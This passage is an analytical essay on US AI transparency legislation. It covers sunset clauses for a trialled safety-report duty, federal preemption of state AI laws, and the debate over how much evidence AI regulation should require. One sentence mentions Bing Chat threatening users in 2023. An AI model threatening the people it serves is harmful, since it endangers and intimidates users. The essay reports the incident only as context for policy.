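A duty can pass its trial and still expire because Congress doesn't vote on renewing it. If that happens to three in ten duties that pass, a duty with a true 20-point gain survives 63% of the time, compared with 90% if Congress always acts on the trial's result.

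The June draft included a fix for a case of this kind. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some legal risks when they share information about cyber threats, and Congress set it to expire after ten years. Few people had argued that the law was a failure, but it lapsed at the end of September 2025, as the federal government shut down. Congress revived it in November with a short extension. The draft would have extended it through fiscal year 2035, but Roll Call reported in June 2026 that a long-term renewal was held up.

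Drafters can choose among several arrangements for the expiry date:

- **Temporary continuation.** The duty runs for six more months if the evaluator has found a clear success and Congress has not voted, or if the evaluator's report is late. Lawmakers should allow this only once. The US research tax credit, with its 16 extensions, shows what can happen otherwise.
- **Expiry of the detail only.** The ordinary report, the incident reports and the duty to follow a published framework have no end date, only a review clause. The fuller report expires. Failure or deadlock then returns companies to the ordinary report and not to silence.
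- **Return of state law.** The federal duty ends and state laws apply again. The statute has to say so. Frazier's bill says the opposite: state laws that it displaced would not revive when the federal ban expired unless later legislation allowed it.

A sunset clause that ends only the detailed requirements suits this trial best, because the trial tests only those requirements. It won't show whether companies should publish a report at all, so a bad result would give no reason to end the ordinary report. But opponents who accept a temporary duty may not accept a permanent core, and the bill may pass only if all of it expires.

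The sunset clause can also allow temporary continuation. This keeps the fuller reporting requirement in force during a short delay, but it also removes some of the pressure to vote, so it should apply only if the trial's result is good or the review report is late. A six-month extension of a duty that had failed its test would reward those who stalled.

A gap can also open at the beginning. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI, praised the FRONTIER Act in *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, but asked Congress not to override state laws until the federal replacements are ready. If the federal override of state laws takes effect on enactment and the federal duty starts a year later, companies would be under neither set of rules for that year. The evaluator could also lose its baseline, because the ordinary reports it planned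 to score that year might never appear.

### Preemption and the lost comparison

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, is usually debated as a question of power, but it also affects how much can be learned from state laws. In *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws* (May 2025), the journalist Lichfield described the states as 50 laboratories whose laws could give federal lawmakers a wealth of data, and argued that a general moratorium would throw that data away. Fiefia made the same case at the December panel.

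The argument is weaker for laws on frontier developers than for other AI laws, and Lichfield partly concedes this. He would let states experiment with rules on how people use AI, but sees a case for a narrow moratorium on rules that constrain developers. Frazier explains the difference by comparing developers with pig farmers. A farmer can raise some animals to California's standards and sell the rest elsewhere, but no laboratory trains a separate model for each state, so Texans also use the model that California has changed.

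Frazier's own bill has this problem. It would have federal officials compare outcomes such as safety incidents between states that have a waiver to regulate AI development and states that don't. If both groups use the same models, the comparison will show little. Transparency reports have the same problem, because anyone in Ohio can read a report that a company has published for California.

State laws do provide other comparisons. From January 2027 the same companies must report incidents to New York sooner than to California, so an evaluator could compare the two reports of an incident to see what the longer deadline adds. The state laws also take effect in different years, so researchers could look for changes in the documents after each date. A ban like the one in the June draft, taking effect in 2027, would end the first comparison within months of its start and stop the Illinois audits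 before they began.

The draft would also have overridden a California law, AB 2013, that makes developers of every size publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office said the reason was the burden on start-ups and open-source developers. That is a fair policy argument, but the override would have removed one of the few groups that researchers could have compared with large companies, namely smaller companies under a documentation duty.

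The lottery replaces the lost comparison group for the fuller report, since it doesn't depend on state borders. But the trial compares only a fuller federal report with an ordinary one, so it can't show whether some arrangement a state might have invented would have worked better than both. The legal scholar Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance as written because it swept away so much state law. The revision that Trahan announced in November would let stricter state laws survive, which would preserve those alternatives but could disturb the trial. If a large state required the fuller report for every release, companies would publish it everywhere and the ordinary group would vanish. Congress could ask states not to regulate that one subject until month 24, which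 is a much smaller request than a three-year ban on everything.

### Whether to wait for evidence at all

Another objection is that the exercise requires too much proof. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high bar for evidence can stop governments from gathering that evidence. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which cover how developers go about it, such as requirements to register models or report on risks. They think poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the process rule produces the missing understanding.

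Casper and colleagues give several reasons why the evidence will not arrive by itself. Companies publish selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on how its Bing Chat came to threaten some users in 2023. Lawyers routinely warn companies against writing down dangers, because an injured customer's lawyer may later use the document in court. Some harms are hard to measure, and there is no record of a new kind of disaster until it occurs. Casper and colleagues add that industries have called for more evidence as a delaying tactic before. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

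The people they criticise include Governor Newsom, who vetoed an earlier California safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked for rules rooted in science. Another is the investor Martin Casado, who wants no new rules until researchers know what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computing. They also criticise a 2024 article by 17 academics, several of whom later worked on the California report. It says that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. Readers are entitled to know about those ties, but they don't make the article's argument wrong.

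The two camps are closer than this suggests. A duty to publish a report is not a large commitment. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues count modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence alongside observed harm, and they recommend policies that generate more evidence. Both camps could support requiring the fuller report, and they would then disagree about how much proof is needed to keep the requirement.

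Lawmakers can roughly estimate the harm from waiting. Assume each fuller report costs $100,000, so reporting on all 30 releases a year for three years costs $9 million. If there is a 40% chance that the duty halves the 12 expected incidents, waiting three years for proof means 2.4 more incidents on average, and acting now is worthwhile if an average incident does more than $3.75 million of damage. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. If the duty has only a 10% chance of preventing one incident in ten, the break-even figure is $75 million per incident.

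Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the burden of process rules light. They have a good case for a registration form, where the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. But a long safety report that nobody can use may also lead officials to believe they are informed when they are not, which is the reason to test the report.

The trial largely meets their objection, since the duty starts in month 0 and nobody waits for proof that AI is dangerous. But the public goes without the fuller report on half of all releases for two years, and the expiry date puts the burden of proof on the duty's supporters. Lawmakers who agree with Casper and colleagues could keep the trial and reverse the default, so that the fuller report stays unless the result is a clear failure. A report with a true gain of 20 points would then end 2.5% of the time instead of 10%, before any extension of the trial,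 but a useless one would survive 11.5% of the time instead of 2.5%.
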